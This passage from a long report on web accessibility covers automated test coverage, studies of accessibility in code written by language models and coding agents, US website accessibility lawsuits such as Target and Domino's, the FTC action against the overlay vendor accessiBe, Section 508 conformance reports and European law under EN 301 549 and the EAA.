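Frameworks, the larger toolkits developers use to build whole sites, can set similar defaults. Next.js, a widely used framework for React, includes several rules from eslint-plugin-jsx-a11y in its standard linter settings. They appear as warnings and don't block anything, but the team doesn't have to turn them on. Similarly, HTML's own `<button>` works from the keyboard by default.

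Shared components also spread mistakes. Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* describes an example in which a page header has eight faults and appears on ten pages. Users meet 80 faults, but Deque counts eight because a developer can fix the header once for all ten pages. Checking a shared component is therefore more useful than running the same check on a single page.

### How much automated tests find

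In that report, Deque found that automated tests caught 57.38% of nearly 300,000 accessibility issues, and human testers found the rest. The issues came from more than 2,000 first-time audits, covering over 13,000 pages and page states. Deque wrote the report to dispute a common belief that automated tests cover only 20 to 30% of accessibility. That belief rests on counting success criteria, and by that measure Deque's own result was similar. Its automated tests found faults under 16 of the 50 criteria in WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA. Deque also counted individual issues because some kinds of fault are much more common than others.

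The word "issues" is ambiguous. In *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, Roselli asked Twitter users what it meant in claims of this kind. Of 206 people, 43% chose WCAG success criteria and 38% chose the tool's own list of items. Roselli admits that the poll was unscientific, but a buyer who takes "issues" to mean success criteria would badly misread Deque's 57%.

A second dispute concerned Criterion 4.1.1, which required code to be free of certain syntax errors and which W3C removed in WCAG 2.2. These errors made up 11.69% of the issues in Deque's data, and automated tests found 90% of them, but many had little or no effect on users. Roselli reports that in a 2023 talk, accessibility specialist Steve Faulkner recalculated the total without the 4.1.1 errors and got about 31%.

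Deque's own figures don't support that number:

| What is counted | Found automatically | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | 16 | 50 | 32% |
| Issues, all criteria | 169,242 | 294,958 | 57% |
| Issues without criterion 4.1.1 | 138,105 | 260,470 | 53% |

Faulkner's exact figure was 31.16%, which is the unweighted average of the percentages for the fifteen criteria that Deque lists by name, with criterion 4.1.1 set to zero. This average counts a page's language setting, with 2,173 issues, as much as contrast, with 88,714. Roselli was right to warn that the match with the traditional 30% might be a coincidence.

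Automated tests found 57% of the issues in Deque's sample, but they may not remove the same share of obstacles, because some issues are more serious than others. A payment button that doesn't respond to the keyboard stops some customers from paying, while a pale caption may only annoy them. Contrast made up 30% of the issues, and the tests found 83% of those. They found only 234 of 9,412 keyboard faults, and none of the 9,553 faults in the order in which focus moves through a page. The 57% is also an average, and as a reader commented on Roselli's post, a tool might find anything from none to all of the faults on a particular page.

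No single tool finds even all the issues that automation can detect. Pool (2023), in *Accessibility Metatesting*, ran nine tools on 121 web pages of interest to the American pharmacy company CVS Health, and sorted the tools' 1,327 tests into 245 kinds of issue to make the results comparable. QualWeb, from the University of Lisbon, reported 23,715 instances, axe-core reported 12,364, and the tool that found the fewest reported 3,089. Every tool reported at least seven kinds of issue that no other tool did, and axe-core reported twelve. WAVE, WebAIM's tool, found 240 links without names, while W3C's HTML checker found two.

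Pool accepted each tool's reports as correct, so some of the extra findings may be false positives. A cautious tool like axe-core would then look worse in this comparison than it should. Still, the results suggest that it makes sense to use one reliable tool to block releases and have people review the findings of several less reliable ones.

### Code written by language models

Developers now leave much of this work to AI, which could help or harm accessibility. Suh, Malek and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, compared code written by people and by models for ten established web projects. They had a model summarise each block of the original code, then gave the summary to a separate copy of the model, which rewrote the block without access to the original. The instructions did not mention accessibility. They measured the share of relevant elements that had a fault.

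With IBM's checker, the share was 42.5% for the human code, 34.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 34.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model. QualWeb gave lower shares but the same order. The models did better on contrast and image descriptions and worse on ARIA, the set of attributes, including `aria-label`, that describe complex controls to screen readers. Results varied by project, and GPT-4o beat the human code in only six of the ten by IBM's measure. With the same checker, both models did worse when the prompt told them to follow accessibility guidelines than when it didn't mention accessibility, apparently because they added attributes that conflicted with the rest of the code. Feeding an accessibility report back to the model brought the shares down to about 30%, though the improvement was smaller with QualWeb.

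Developers who use a coding assistant don't necessarily correct its faults. In *CodeA11y* (2025), by Mowar, Peng and colleagues, developers worked on websites with and without GitHub Copilot, and the accessibility of the results did not differ significantly. Participants often assumed that Copilot's code was correct and complete. Code can also be valid without being usable. In a study of ChatGPT 3.5 summarised in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), 96% of the code was valid, but only 56% worked with a screen reader.

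Those models are now old, and coding agents now build whole websites. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three agents, running four recent models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, build 90 course catalogue, meal planner and travel journal websites. They used an automated script to click through each site and ran axe-core, IBM's checker and QualWeb along the way. Eighty of the sites passed every functional test, but all 90 failed the contrast criterion, often because one pale colour recurred in tables, labels and buttons throughout the site. On average, a site had 80 elements with accessibility faults.

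The study has no human-built sites for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents do worse than people. The agents spent nearly half of their actions checking their work, and they mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but none of them ran an accessibility check. axe-core was free and available, but it made no difference because nobody had made using it part of their task.

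Huq and colleagues then rebuilt 24 of the sites with a "Skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. They scored each site as 100 minus the average of the percentage of elements with faults and the percentage of testable criteria it violated. A general accessibility Skill raised the mean score from 88.1 to 92.1. Three blind testers, who compared one pair of sites from each project, found fewer problems in the sites built with the Skill in five of nine comparisons and more in one. A second Skill, with scripts for measuring contrast, cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4%.

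Neither Skill produced a fault-free site. With the general Skill, the sites' average score for working as requested also fell from 97 to 78, while with the contrast Skill it fell only to 94. Some repairs created new faults, as when agents added longer `aria-label` texts that left out the words on the screen, which Label in Name forbids. Agents ran an accessibility check in 11 of 24 cases with the general Skill, compared with 19 of 24 when they had the contrast scripts. Chance may explain part of these differences, since agents can build quite different sites from the same instructions. But a team that wants the benefit would be wise to run both the accessibility test and its ordinary tests in the pipeline, where the agent can't skip them.

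*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who worked in roughly this way. Over 12 weeks, the engineer used coding agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, the engineer added a linter rule or another automatic control on later changes. The engineer is one of the paper's authors, and a single project can't show how well the method works for others. The method has a practical advantage over correcting the agent each time, because the rule still applies when a different agent or a new colleague writes the next change.

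## Target, Domino's and the American lawsuits over inaccessible websites

axe-core is free, but somebody still has to decide to run it and repair what it finds. In the United States, that decision often follows a letter from a lawyer. Disabled people have brought thousands of suits over websites they couldn't use, most of them under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Congress passed that law in 1990, before businesses had websites.

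Title III of the ADA bars a "place of public accommodation", such as a restaurant, cinema or bank, from discriminating against disabled customers. It doesn't mention websites. The Justice Department told a senator in 1996 that the law covered them, but it has never set a technical standard for private businesses (its 2024 rule applies only to state and local governments). Judges have therefore had to decide whether a law about places covers a shop's website and, if so, what the shop must do to comply.

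### National Federation of the Blind v. Target

In 2006 Target had about 1,400 stores, and customers could use its website to look up opening hours, refill a prescription, order photo prints for collection or print coupons to use in a store. The National Federation of the Blind and Bruce Sexton, a blind student, sued Target in February of that year because blind people could not use the site. According to Out-Law News' *Target's $6m web accessibility payout is a warning to all US sites*, the faults they alleged included images with no text alternatives and a purchase process that customers could not complete without a mouse.

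Target asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that disability law covers only physical spaces and that nobody had kept blind people out of its stores. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *National Federation of the Blind v. Target Corporation* (2006). She wrote that the ADA covers the services *of* a place of public accommodation, not just services *in* one. Target's reading would have required stores to provide disabled customers with little more than physical access, such as ramps and lifts.

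However, the appeals court above Judge Patel had held that the "place" must be a physical one, so a plaintiff had to show a connection, or nexus, between the website and a store. Patel found one because Target.com worked in many ways as "a gateway to the stores".

The ruling was narrow. The law firm Proskauer notes that it excluded services on the site unrelated to the stores. Out-Law News reports that Patel let the case go ahead without holding that Target.com, or any other website, had to be accessible. By her reasoning, the ADA would not have applied to Amazon or eBay. But she later indicated that two California civil rights laws that Target was also accused of breaking did not require a link to a store. Those laws allow damages, which the ADA does not.

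The two sides settled in August 2008, before a trial. Target set up a $6 million fund for blind Californians who had met barriers on the site since February 2003. Each could claim $3,500 per incident for up to two incidents, so the fund could pay about 1,700 claims in full. The Northern District of California's final judgment, *National Federation of the Blind et al v. Target Corporation* (2009), defines a nationwide class of customers and a Californian one but limits the fund to the Californians, so blind customers elsewhere got a better website but no money.

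The settlement also required Target to make 18 changes to its site by the end of February 2009. For three years, the company had to run automated tests every quarter and have 5 to 15 blind people test the site annually. An outside expert would also assess the site each year. WebAIM's *Target lawsuit settled* lists other terms, including at least one day of accessibility training for Target's web developers. Target would pay the Federation $90,000 to certify the site and monitor it for the first year, then $40,000 a year. Having the organisation that had sued Target inspect the site gave blind people some control over the result, but the payments also gave the Federation a financial interest in the arrangement.

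Target admitted nothing and maintained that its site was already accessible. *National Federation of the Blind and Target Agree to Class Action Settlement* (Danielsen, 2008), the Federation's announcement, quotes the president of Target.com calling the remaining work "further refinements".

WebAIM was pleased for the claimants but disappointed that the case set no precedent. It argued that companies too small to attract an expensive lawsuit could carry on as before. The $6 million settlement was small for Target, about 50 minutes of its 2007 revenue, although WebAIM thought it far more than accessibility would have cost in the first place. In 2008 WebAIM feared that the settlement would have little influence, but in its later history of American law it credited the case with starting a shift among similar businesses. WebAIM based neither judgement on measurements of those businesses' sites.

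### Robles v. Domino's

In July 2015 Guillermo Robles, who is blind, tried to order a pizza on the Domino's website, but his screen reader could not read several parts of it. He tried again the next year without success and sued Domino's in September 2016.

Domino's, like Target, denied that the ADA covered its website. It had more success arguing that it could not fairly be liable for breaking requirements nobody had written down, since the Justice Department still had not issued the web accessibility regulations it had been considering since 2010. In March 2017 the trial court held that the ADA covered the site but accepted this second argument and dismissed the case until the Department acted. The Department abandoned the planned regulations that December, so Robles might have waited indefinitely.

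The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the case in January 2019. Judge Owens (2019), in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza*, wrote that the Constitution entitles a company to "fair notice of its legal duties, not a blueprint for compliance". Domino's had been on notice since 1996, when the Department announced that the ADA applied to websites. The court adopted Patel's reasoning about the connection to a physical place, since customers used the website and app to order from Domino's restaurants. It did not decide what the law requires of websites without such a connection.

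Owens gave WCAG a limited role. Robles wanted a court order requiring Domino's to meet WCAG 2.0, and Domino's objected that WCAG was a set of private guidelines with no legal force. The court held that Domino's liability depended on the ADA's own terms, such as whether blind customers received "full and equal enjoyment" of its services. But if Domino's had broken the law, the trial judge could order it to meet WCAG as the remedy. Courts could therefore use the ADA's broad wording to decide whether a company was at fault, and a testable standard to specify what its developers should repair.

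The Supreme Court declined to hear Domino's appeal, and the dispute went back to the trial court. In *Guillermo Robles v. Domino's Pizza LLC* (2021), Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California decided most of the case without a trial. Domino's now argued that independent franchisees ran its Californian restaurants. Bernal answered that only the parent company could change the website. Domino's also pointed to a telephone line for blind customers, added after Robles sued. Robles had called it twice and given up each time after more than 45 minutes. Bernal wrote that no one who had "ever been hungry for a pizza" would accept this as a substitute.

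The evidence about the site itself was less clear. Robles had used Internet Explorer, which his own expert called outdated, so some of his trouble might have come from his software. Domino's expert, who is also blind, ordered a pizza from the website in September 2020 but could not schedule an order for later. Four years into the case, nobody on either side had found the site fully accessible, and Bernal treated that as decisive.

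By then Domino's had changed its website about 7,600 times and its app about 5,200 times since the suit began, roughly seven changes a day in total. In suits over physical shops, the plaintiff must list each barrier in the complaint. Bernal did not apply that rule here, because Robles would have had to keep rewriting his complaint as the site changed.

Bernal ordered Domino's to make its website comply with WCAG 2.0 and to pay Robles $4,000 under California law. Robles had asked for $4,000 for each visit, but Bernal treated the visits as a single violation. He did not rule on the app because the company's expert had used it successfully. According to *What was Robles v. Domino’s Pizza?*, the two sides settled in June 2022 without publishing the terms.

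### Gil v. Winn-Dixie and the shops without a shop

In a Florida case, by contrast, the company won on appeal. Juan Carlos Gil, a blind customer of the grocery chain Winn-Dixie, could not use its website with his screen reader. He won at trial in June 2017, and the judge ordered the company to meet WCAG 2.0, adopt an accessibility policy and train its employees. The appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama reversed that judgment in April 2021. It accepted that Gil could not use the site but held that this did not keep him from the store's services, because the site sold nothing and customers who arranged a pharmacy pickup there paid in the store.

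In Patel's ruling, prescription refills were among the services that connected Target.com to Target's stores. The Florida appeal concerned a similar service but had the opposite result. The appeals court withdrew that decision in December 2021 because the trial judge's order had expired, leaving nothing to decide, although WebAIM describes the decision as still holding in the three states. The decision therefore binds nobody, but companies can still cite its reasoning in other courts.

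The bigger unsettled question is whether the ADA covers businesses that exist only online. *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*, by Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues, reports that federal appeals courts have given conflicting signals. According to Launey and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth, which defends businesses in these cases, state and federal appeals courts in California have held that the law does not cover online-only businesses, while most federal trial judges in New York who have considered the question have held that it does. An online shop that sells across the country can therefore face a viable suit in one state and not in another.

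### Why people file so many suits

Under the ADA, a private plaintiff can win legal fees and a court order to repair the site, but not damages. Congress made the losing side pay the fees because people who suffer discrimination often can't afford a lawyer. California and New York laws also allow damages, so plaintiffs commonly sue under both federal and state law.

Most companies sued over an inaccessible website settle, since they usually have little to gain from fighting. Sommerfield and colleagues write that a settlement typically costs far less than a defence, and that a company that loses may have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers as well as its own. Companies have won a few cases by arguing that the plaintiff lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show that the barriers actually interfered with their use of the site and that they intend to return.

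Finding a company to sue also takes little effort. A wheelchair user who sues over a restaurant's steps normally has to visit the restaurant, whereas Launey and Vu point out that website plaintiffs don't need to leave home. Lawyers can run the same free checkers that developers use in their pipelines, and find a fault such as a button without a name just as quickly. A scan can produce a list of faults for a blind client to confirm, though it can't establish standing.

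Seyfarth has counted federal suits over website accessibility since 2017:

| Year | All federal courts | New York | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | 335 | 325 | 9 |
| 2018 | 2,258 | 1,564 | 576 | 10 |
| 2019 | 2,256 | 1,358 | 529 | 121 |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 1,694 | 302 | 223 |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 360 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 126 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 30 |
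| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 4 |

Judging by the state totals, lawyers seem to file where they expect to do well. California's total collapsed after courts there ruled out suits against online-only businesses. New York's fell by more than half after 2022, and Launey and Vu report that federal judges there have become stricter about standing, which has led many plaintiffs to use state courts instead. They attribute the national rise in 2025 partly to lawyers who are new to the field. All of these changes could have happened without websites becoming more or less accessible.

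Federal counts also miss the many suits filed in state courts. UsableNet's *2025 Year–End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* (2025) counts 3,195 federal suits up to mid-December and another 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, also includes suits over apps and video. It reports that federal filings fell slightly in 2025, while Seyfarth reports a rise of 27%. Their federal totals for 2025 nearly agree, so they must have counted 2024 differently.

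Website suits made up 36% of the 8,667 federal suits that Seyfarth counted under Title III in 2025. Most of the others concern physical places. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 Title III suits in the first half of 2026, 9% more than a year earlier. These newest figures cover only the combined total, so they don't show whether website suits rose. California accounts for 2,426 of the 5,006. Its federal courts received only four website suits in all of 2025, so nearly all of the California suits probably concern parking spaces, counters and other parts of buildings.

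### Do lawsuits improve websites?

The most direct test of whether legal action affected accessibility used archived websites. Researchers chose five organisations that had faced legal action: AOL, Southwest Airlines, Priceline, the retailer Claire's and MARTA, Atlanta's transit authority. Where they could, they took two archived versions of each site per year and scored the barriers on the home page and the pages one level below it. They compared the scores with those of randomly chosen websites and of a similar-sized company in the same industry that nobody had sued. The results supported an effect for MARTA, Southwest and Priceline, but the evidence was weaker for AOL and Claire's.

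The scores don't closely match the legal outcomes. MARTA lost its case in 2002, and Priceline settled with New York's attorney general. Southwest won because a judge held that its "virtual" ticket counters were not physical places, yet its site still appears to have improved. AOL had promised in a settlement to make its content accessible, but the evidence that it improved was weaker. Perhaps bad publicity or fear of another suit matters as much as a court order, or perhaps Southwest would have improved its site anyway. The researchers studied only five organisations, which they picked for convenience, and that is too few to tell. They also looked only at pages near the front of each site, so the study can't show whether a blind customer could complete a purchase.

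Evidence from more recent cases is indirect. The Domino's site became more usable during the litigation, at least for an expert with up-to-date software, but it still had faults after thousands of changes. UsableNet found that 1,427 of the federal suits in 2025, or 45%, were against companies that had been sued before, and infers that companies make only partial repairs after the first suit. That is plausible, but the figure would also be high if lawyers preferred to sue well-known retailers, and 36% of the 500 largest online retailers were sued that year. A site that changes several times a day can also acquire new faults after a proper repair. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same sites before the first suit, after the settlement and again a year or two later.

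Some of the sharpest criticism of mass filing comes from lawyers who represent disabled people. They complain that a few firms file hundreds of suits, settle quickly for fees and never say whether anyone fixed the website. They worry that this makes disabled people look greedy and encourages legislators to weaken the law. The National Federation of the Blind shares part of this concern. In July 2019 it passed a resolution urging lawyers to contact companies before suing where possible and to put settlements in public documents with specific steps and dates.

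The same organisation still defends litigation. After the Target settlement, its spokesman told Out-Law News that a lawsuit was "a strategy of last resort" and that an agreement reached without one was just as valid. Jared Smith of WebAIM understood that Target had received complaints before the suit and refused to act on them. Negotiation can work if a company is willing. Bank of America, for example, signed an agreement about its website in 2000 without being sued. But companies have less reason to negotiate if they know that nobody will sue. Sommerfield and colleagues expect little enforcement of Title III from the current Justice Department, so government lawsuits are unlikely to replace private ones.

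Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make plaintiffs notify a business and give it time to repair its site before they could sue. This would protect a small shop that had never heard of WCAG. Disability organisations reasonably object that the notice requirement would prolong the barriers, since a company could safely do nothing until it received a letter. A bill introduced in 2025 would instead extend the law to online-only businesses and require the government to write an enforceable standard, with no waiting period before a suit.

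How often a person sues is a poor guide to whether a case deserves sympathy, because someone who shops online with a screen reader may meet barriers on many sites. Domino's called Robles "a serial litigant who files lawsuits for money", but the judge noted that this did not dispute the facts at issue, such as that Robles would order from Domino's again if he could. The settlement terms are more informative. Target had to train its developers and let blind people test the site for three years, and the agreement was public. When a settlement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it led to repairs or only to a payment.

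### Overlays, the product sold to worried businesses

Vendors offered small businesses that had received a lawyer's letter a quick fix called an overlay, or widget, which is a script added to a finished website. accessiBe, a New York company, advertised its accessWidget as a way to comply with the ADA and WCAG "in 48 hours for only $490 per year", according to the regulator's complaint, as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson.

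The script runs in the visitor's browser and edits the DOM the browser built from the page, so it can make some real repairs. On the bus company's site, it could guess from the file name `cart.png` what the nameless button shows and add an `aria-label`. It can also enlarge text, change colours or add a panel where visitors choose these settings.

An overlay has to guess what the page's author meant, much as early screen readers guessed from drawing commands. Recognising a picture of a cart may not reveal whether the button opens the cart or adds a ticket to it. A line of large bold text may be a heading or an advertising slogan. Repairing a payment dialog is harder still, because the overlay has to manage keyboard focus in a dialog it did not build. If another company's server supplies the payment window, the browser's security rules normally prevent the overlay from editing its contents.

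The script also leaves the website's own code unchanged. The faults come back whenever the script fails to load, and developers can keep copying the same unlabeled button into new pages. A business avoids both problems by labeling the button in its own code.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with accessiBe. The FTC alleged that accessWidget did not make every customer's site comply with WCAG, although the company had claimed it would. According to the passages Fredrikson quotes, the widget had in some cases failed to repair basic parts of a page, including menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers.

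The final order, which the FTC approved that April, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million, equal to about 2,000 annual subscriptions at the advertised price. The company may no longer claim without evidence that its automated products can make any website meet WCAG or keep it compliant. According to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*, the order lasts 20 years and requires annual compliance reports. accessiBe can still sell the widget, since the case concerned its advertising. Because the company settled, no court tested the Commission's technical allegations.

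Many disabled users had already rejected the overlay. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, points to the tools and guides that people have made to block it. Roselli is not a neutral observer, having collected the company's claims since 2020 in a post that is now 23,000 words long. But Sommerfield and colleagues also write that overlays often create barriers for screen readers. They object on legal grounds too, arguing that a separate version of the site for disabled people is not equal treatment. One of them, Eve Hill, represented organisations of blind people in the Domino's appeal, though the group's advice is written for businesses.

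The vendors' best argument is that a shop with three employees may be unable to pay for an audit and a developer, and that some automatic repairs may be better than none. That would be a reasonable case for selling the product as a partial and temporary aid, but it does not support a promise of full compliance. Such a promise could persuade a shop that it no longer needs to repair its own code.

The widget did not prevent lawsuits against its buyers either. UsableNet's monthly figures for 2025 add up to 1,416 suits against companies that had a widget on their site, about 28% of all the suits it counted. Sommerfield and colleagues put the share for 2024 at about 25%. UsableNet sells a competing service. The percentages also do not show that widgets attract lawsuits, because if 28% of comparable online shops use a widget, shops with one face the same risk as shops without one. Even then, the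 widget, at $490 a year, would not have reduced its buyers' risk of being sued.

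## Section 508 and EN 301 549: accessibility as a condition of sale

A government can check an overlay vendor's claims more easily than a shop with three employees can. It buys software in large quantities, can hire people to test it and can refuse to pay for a product that fails. Purchasing rules make that refusal a policy because they require public bodies to buy technology that meets an accessibility standard.

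Suppose the firm that makes the bus company's ticketing software also wants to sell it to a city, and the city asks for proof that blind residents can buy a ticket. The firm could build a separate version for the city, but it would then have to maintain both. It is usually cheaper to label the cart button once, in the product that every customer gets. The bus company then receives the label with its next update, even though it never asked about accessibility.

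For this to happen, the order must be worth more than the repairs cost, and the firm must believe that the city will reject a product that fails. The city also needs someone who can tell whether it fails. If only one firm makes software that does the job, the city can't credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

### Section 508 from 1998 to 2017

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act is the US federal government's accessibility rule for buying technology. Congress added it in 1986 but gave it little force until 1998. Under the 1998 version, when federal agencies develop, buy, maintain or use technology, they must give disabled employees and members of the public access comparable to everyone else's. The 1998 law also required the US Access Board to write standards and allowed disabled people to file complaints against an agency or sue it. Because the duty falls on the agency, a vendor that ignores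 Section 508 doesn't break the law, but it may lose the sale.

The Board published its first standards in December 2000, with separate requirements for each type of product, such as websites, telephones and desktop computers. Agencies had to follow the standards from June 2001. The division by product made less sense once a telephone could also browse the web and run software. The Board began a revision in 2006 and finished it in January 2017. The new rule adopted WCAG 2.0 at levels A and AA, and applied it to documents and software as well as websites. Agencies had to comply from January 2018, five months before W3C published WCAG 2.1.

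If no product on the market meets every requirement, the agency must buy the one that best meets the standards and still serves its needs. This is sensible, since an agency can't stop work until a fully compliant product exists, but it also means that a vendor's product only has to be more accessible than its competitors. To compare products, the agency needs the same information from each vendor.

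### An accessibility conformance report, row by row

That information usually comes on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, publishes the blank form. It first developed the form in 2001 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. A VPAT that a vendor has completed is called an accessibility conformance report.

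Each row covers one requirement, and the vendor chooses from a short list of terms. "Supports" means the product has at least one way of meeting the criterion without known defects. "Partially supports" means some functions fail it, and "does not support" means most do. "Not applicable" means the criterion is irrelevant to the product. The WCAG 2.0 criteria at levels A and AA take up 38 rows, and further tables cover hardware, software and support services.

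The ticketing firm's report might include these five rows:

| Criterion | Conformance level | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content (A) | Partially supports | Most images have text alternatives. Some toolbar icons do not. |
| 1.2.2 Captions, Prerecorded (A) | Not applicable | The product contains no video. |
| 1.4.3 Contrast, Minimum (AA) | Supports | Body text is #767676 or darker on white. |
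| 2.1.1 Keyboard (A) | Partially supports | The date picker requires a mouse. We plan to fix this in the next release. |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (A) | Supports | |

The first row lists a fault but doesn't identify which icons lack a text alternative. A missing text alternative matters far more for the shopping cart than for a decorative bus. The captions row may be true today, but it will be out of date as soon as the firm adds a video tutorial.

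The contrast row is the easiest to check because it gives a specific colour, #767676, which barely passes on white. But the remark covers only body text, so the city should also ask about buttons and error messages.

The problem in the keyboard row is more serious than it sounds, because a passenger who depends on the keyboard can't enter a date and so can't buy a ticket. "Partially supports" is still the correct term, because the rating is based on individual functions, not on whether a passenger can complete a purchase. The firm is bound to make the promised repair only if the city writes a date for it into the contract.

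The last row covers the criterion that a nameless button fails. The firm claims full support there without explanation, although it reports in the first row that some toolbar icons have no text alternative. If those icons are buttons with no other label, they have no name, and the two rows contradict each other. A specialist would notice this and run axe-core on the purchase screens, but a purchasing officer who only counts the "supports" entries would miss it.

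Even an honest seller can mislead a buyer with this form. The definition of "supports" depends on known defects, and a firm that has never tested its product knows of none. "Partially supports" can describe one bad icon or nearly half the product. A firm that tests thoroughly also finds and reports more faults, so it looks less accessible than a competitor that tested nothing.

A VPAT is still useful to a buyer who can question its claims. Mike Gifford, a strategist at the digital services firm CivicActions, argues in Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment* that purchasing teams need an accessibility expert who can read one and "understand what the vendors are claiming".

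### How often federal agencies check what they buy

Every year GSA asks federal agencies how well they follow Section 508. Agencies and their components sent 212 responses for fiscal 2025. GSA's *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* puts average conformance at 1.96 on a 5-point scale. Fewer than half of the agencies' most-used web pages, documents and other items fully met the standard. Agencies usually include accessibility in the purchasing process, but fewer than 30% almost always verify that what they receive conforms.

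The average comes from 60 agencies, because components did not submit conformance data separately. Scores ranged from 0 to 4.94. GSA's *Findings* places 35 of the 60 in the lowest two of five brackets and eight in the highest. GSA concludes that an agency's size did not determine its result, but six of the eight agencies with at least 75,000 employees were in the lowest two brackets. Eight agencies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are presumably among the biggest buyers, whose refusal a vendor would notice most.

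FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds* reports that, among the most-viewed items, 37% of public web pages and documents fully conformed, as did 41% of internal pages and 45% of public videos. A year earlier, the figure for the most-visited public websites was 23%. The rise from 23% to 37% doesn't show that accessibility improved, because the Office of Management and Budget had changed the criteria and fewer agencies took part. GSA's *Understanding Federal ICT Accessibility Outcomes* explains that the agency treats fiscal 2025 as a new baseline.

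These results are also self-reported, and Federal News Network writes that in fiscal 2024, 182 of the 245 reporting entities gave at least one answer that failed GSA's validation checks. The survey has the same weakness as the vendor's form. GSA found that agencies that test more of their technology tend to report lower conformance, while those that test a narrow selection often report high conformance for that selection. About half of the agencies don't routinely test at all.

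Agencies that reported better management, purchasing and testing also reported better conformance. GSA says that effective implementation "drives" accessibility, but each agency supplied both sets of answers, and a well-run agency may do well at both for other reasons. The Social Security Administration was the only major agency to score "very high" in all five of GSA's categories. Eve Hill, a disability rights lawyer, told FedScoop that the agency's result shows what happens when agencies adopt policies and follow them. The Department of Justice, which wrote the 2024 web accessibility rule for state and local governments, scored "low" or "very low" in every category.

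Section 508's weak point is verification. In fiscal 2024, about 46% of agencies said they checked deliverables only sometimes or never. A vendor that has delivered to several such agencies has learned that it can ignore the accessibility clause without consequence. Gifford says that no other organisation buys as many digital products as the US government, but that its vendors have not built accessible software for 30 years. That is too harsh on vendors that did improve. The survey of agencies can't show what software would be like without Section 508, but it suggests that many agencies include the clause without the threat of enforcement that is supposed to make vendors comply.

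GSA wants agencies to make purchasing "a primary lever" by checking vendors' claims and enforcing their contracts. It also recommends that agencies consider a product's accessibility record at renewal and include contract terms that let them alter the product themselves. Renewal may be the best opportunity, since by then the agency's disabled employees have used the product and don't need to rely on the vendor's form.

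### How a European purchasing standard became market law

In 2005 the European Commission asked Europe's three standards bodies to write accessibility requirements that public buyers could put into their tenders. The resulting standard, EN 301 549, was published in 2014. It covers websites, software, telephones, ticket machines and support services, and it includes WCAG's criteria. After the Access Board adopted WCAG in 2017, a vendor could largely satisfy American and European public buyers with the same product.

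The European Union then used the standard for more than purchasing. A 2016 directive required public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible, with EN 301 549 as the technical reference. The European Accessibility Act (EAA), adopted in 2019, extended accessibility requirements to private companies that sell to consumers. Since 28 June 2025 it has applied to online shops, banking, e-books and other services. It also covers products, and the French consumer protection authority lists computers, smartphones, payment terminals, televisions and e-readers among those it checks (DGCCRF, 2025).

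A vendor can avoid a purchasing rule by selling to other customers, but the European Accessibility Act (EAA) applies to sales to consumers throughout the European Union, wherever the seller is based. Service companies with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover are exempt. A larger company does not have to meet a requirement that would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally change the service, but it has to document its reasons.

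The EAA sets broad requirements, such as making a service perceivable and operable. EN 301 549 supplies the detail through European law's presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume a company that meets an officially listed standard also meets the law. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the law's requirements.

The standards bodies published version 4.1.1 of EN 301 549 on 2 September 2026. According to Level Access (2026), an accessibility company, it incorporates WCAG 2.2 at level AA and gives a presumption of conformity once the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026), a W3C forum for practitioners, recorded in September that the Commission planned to list it on 30 November. The delay affected enforcement in Denmark, where the group noted in February that the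 regulator would not take active measures until the standards were in place.

### Auchan and Carrefour in court

The first two court rulings came from France, where associations of blind people acted before the regulator did. In July 2025 apiDV and Droit Pluriel sent formal notices to the retailers Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, a frozen food chain. According to Silktide (2026), which sells website testing software, the associations collected accounts from visually impaired shoppers, formed a committee of blind and partially sighted testers and picked sites that had done particularly badly. In November they asked the courts for urgent orders.

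A judge in Lille ruled for Auchan on 5 May 2026 because of the company's turnover, although Auchan did not dispute that its site fell short of the standard. The judge called the site's accessibility "fairly low". Silktide reports strong or major failures in 13 of the 19 sections the associations audited, while Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, gives nine of 13.

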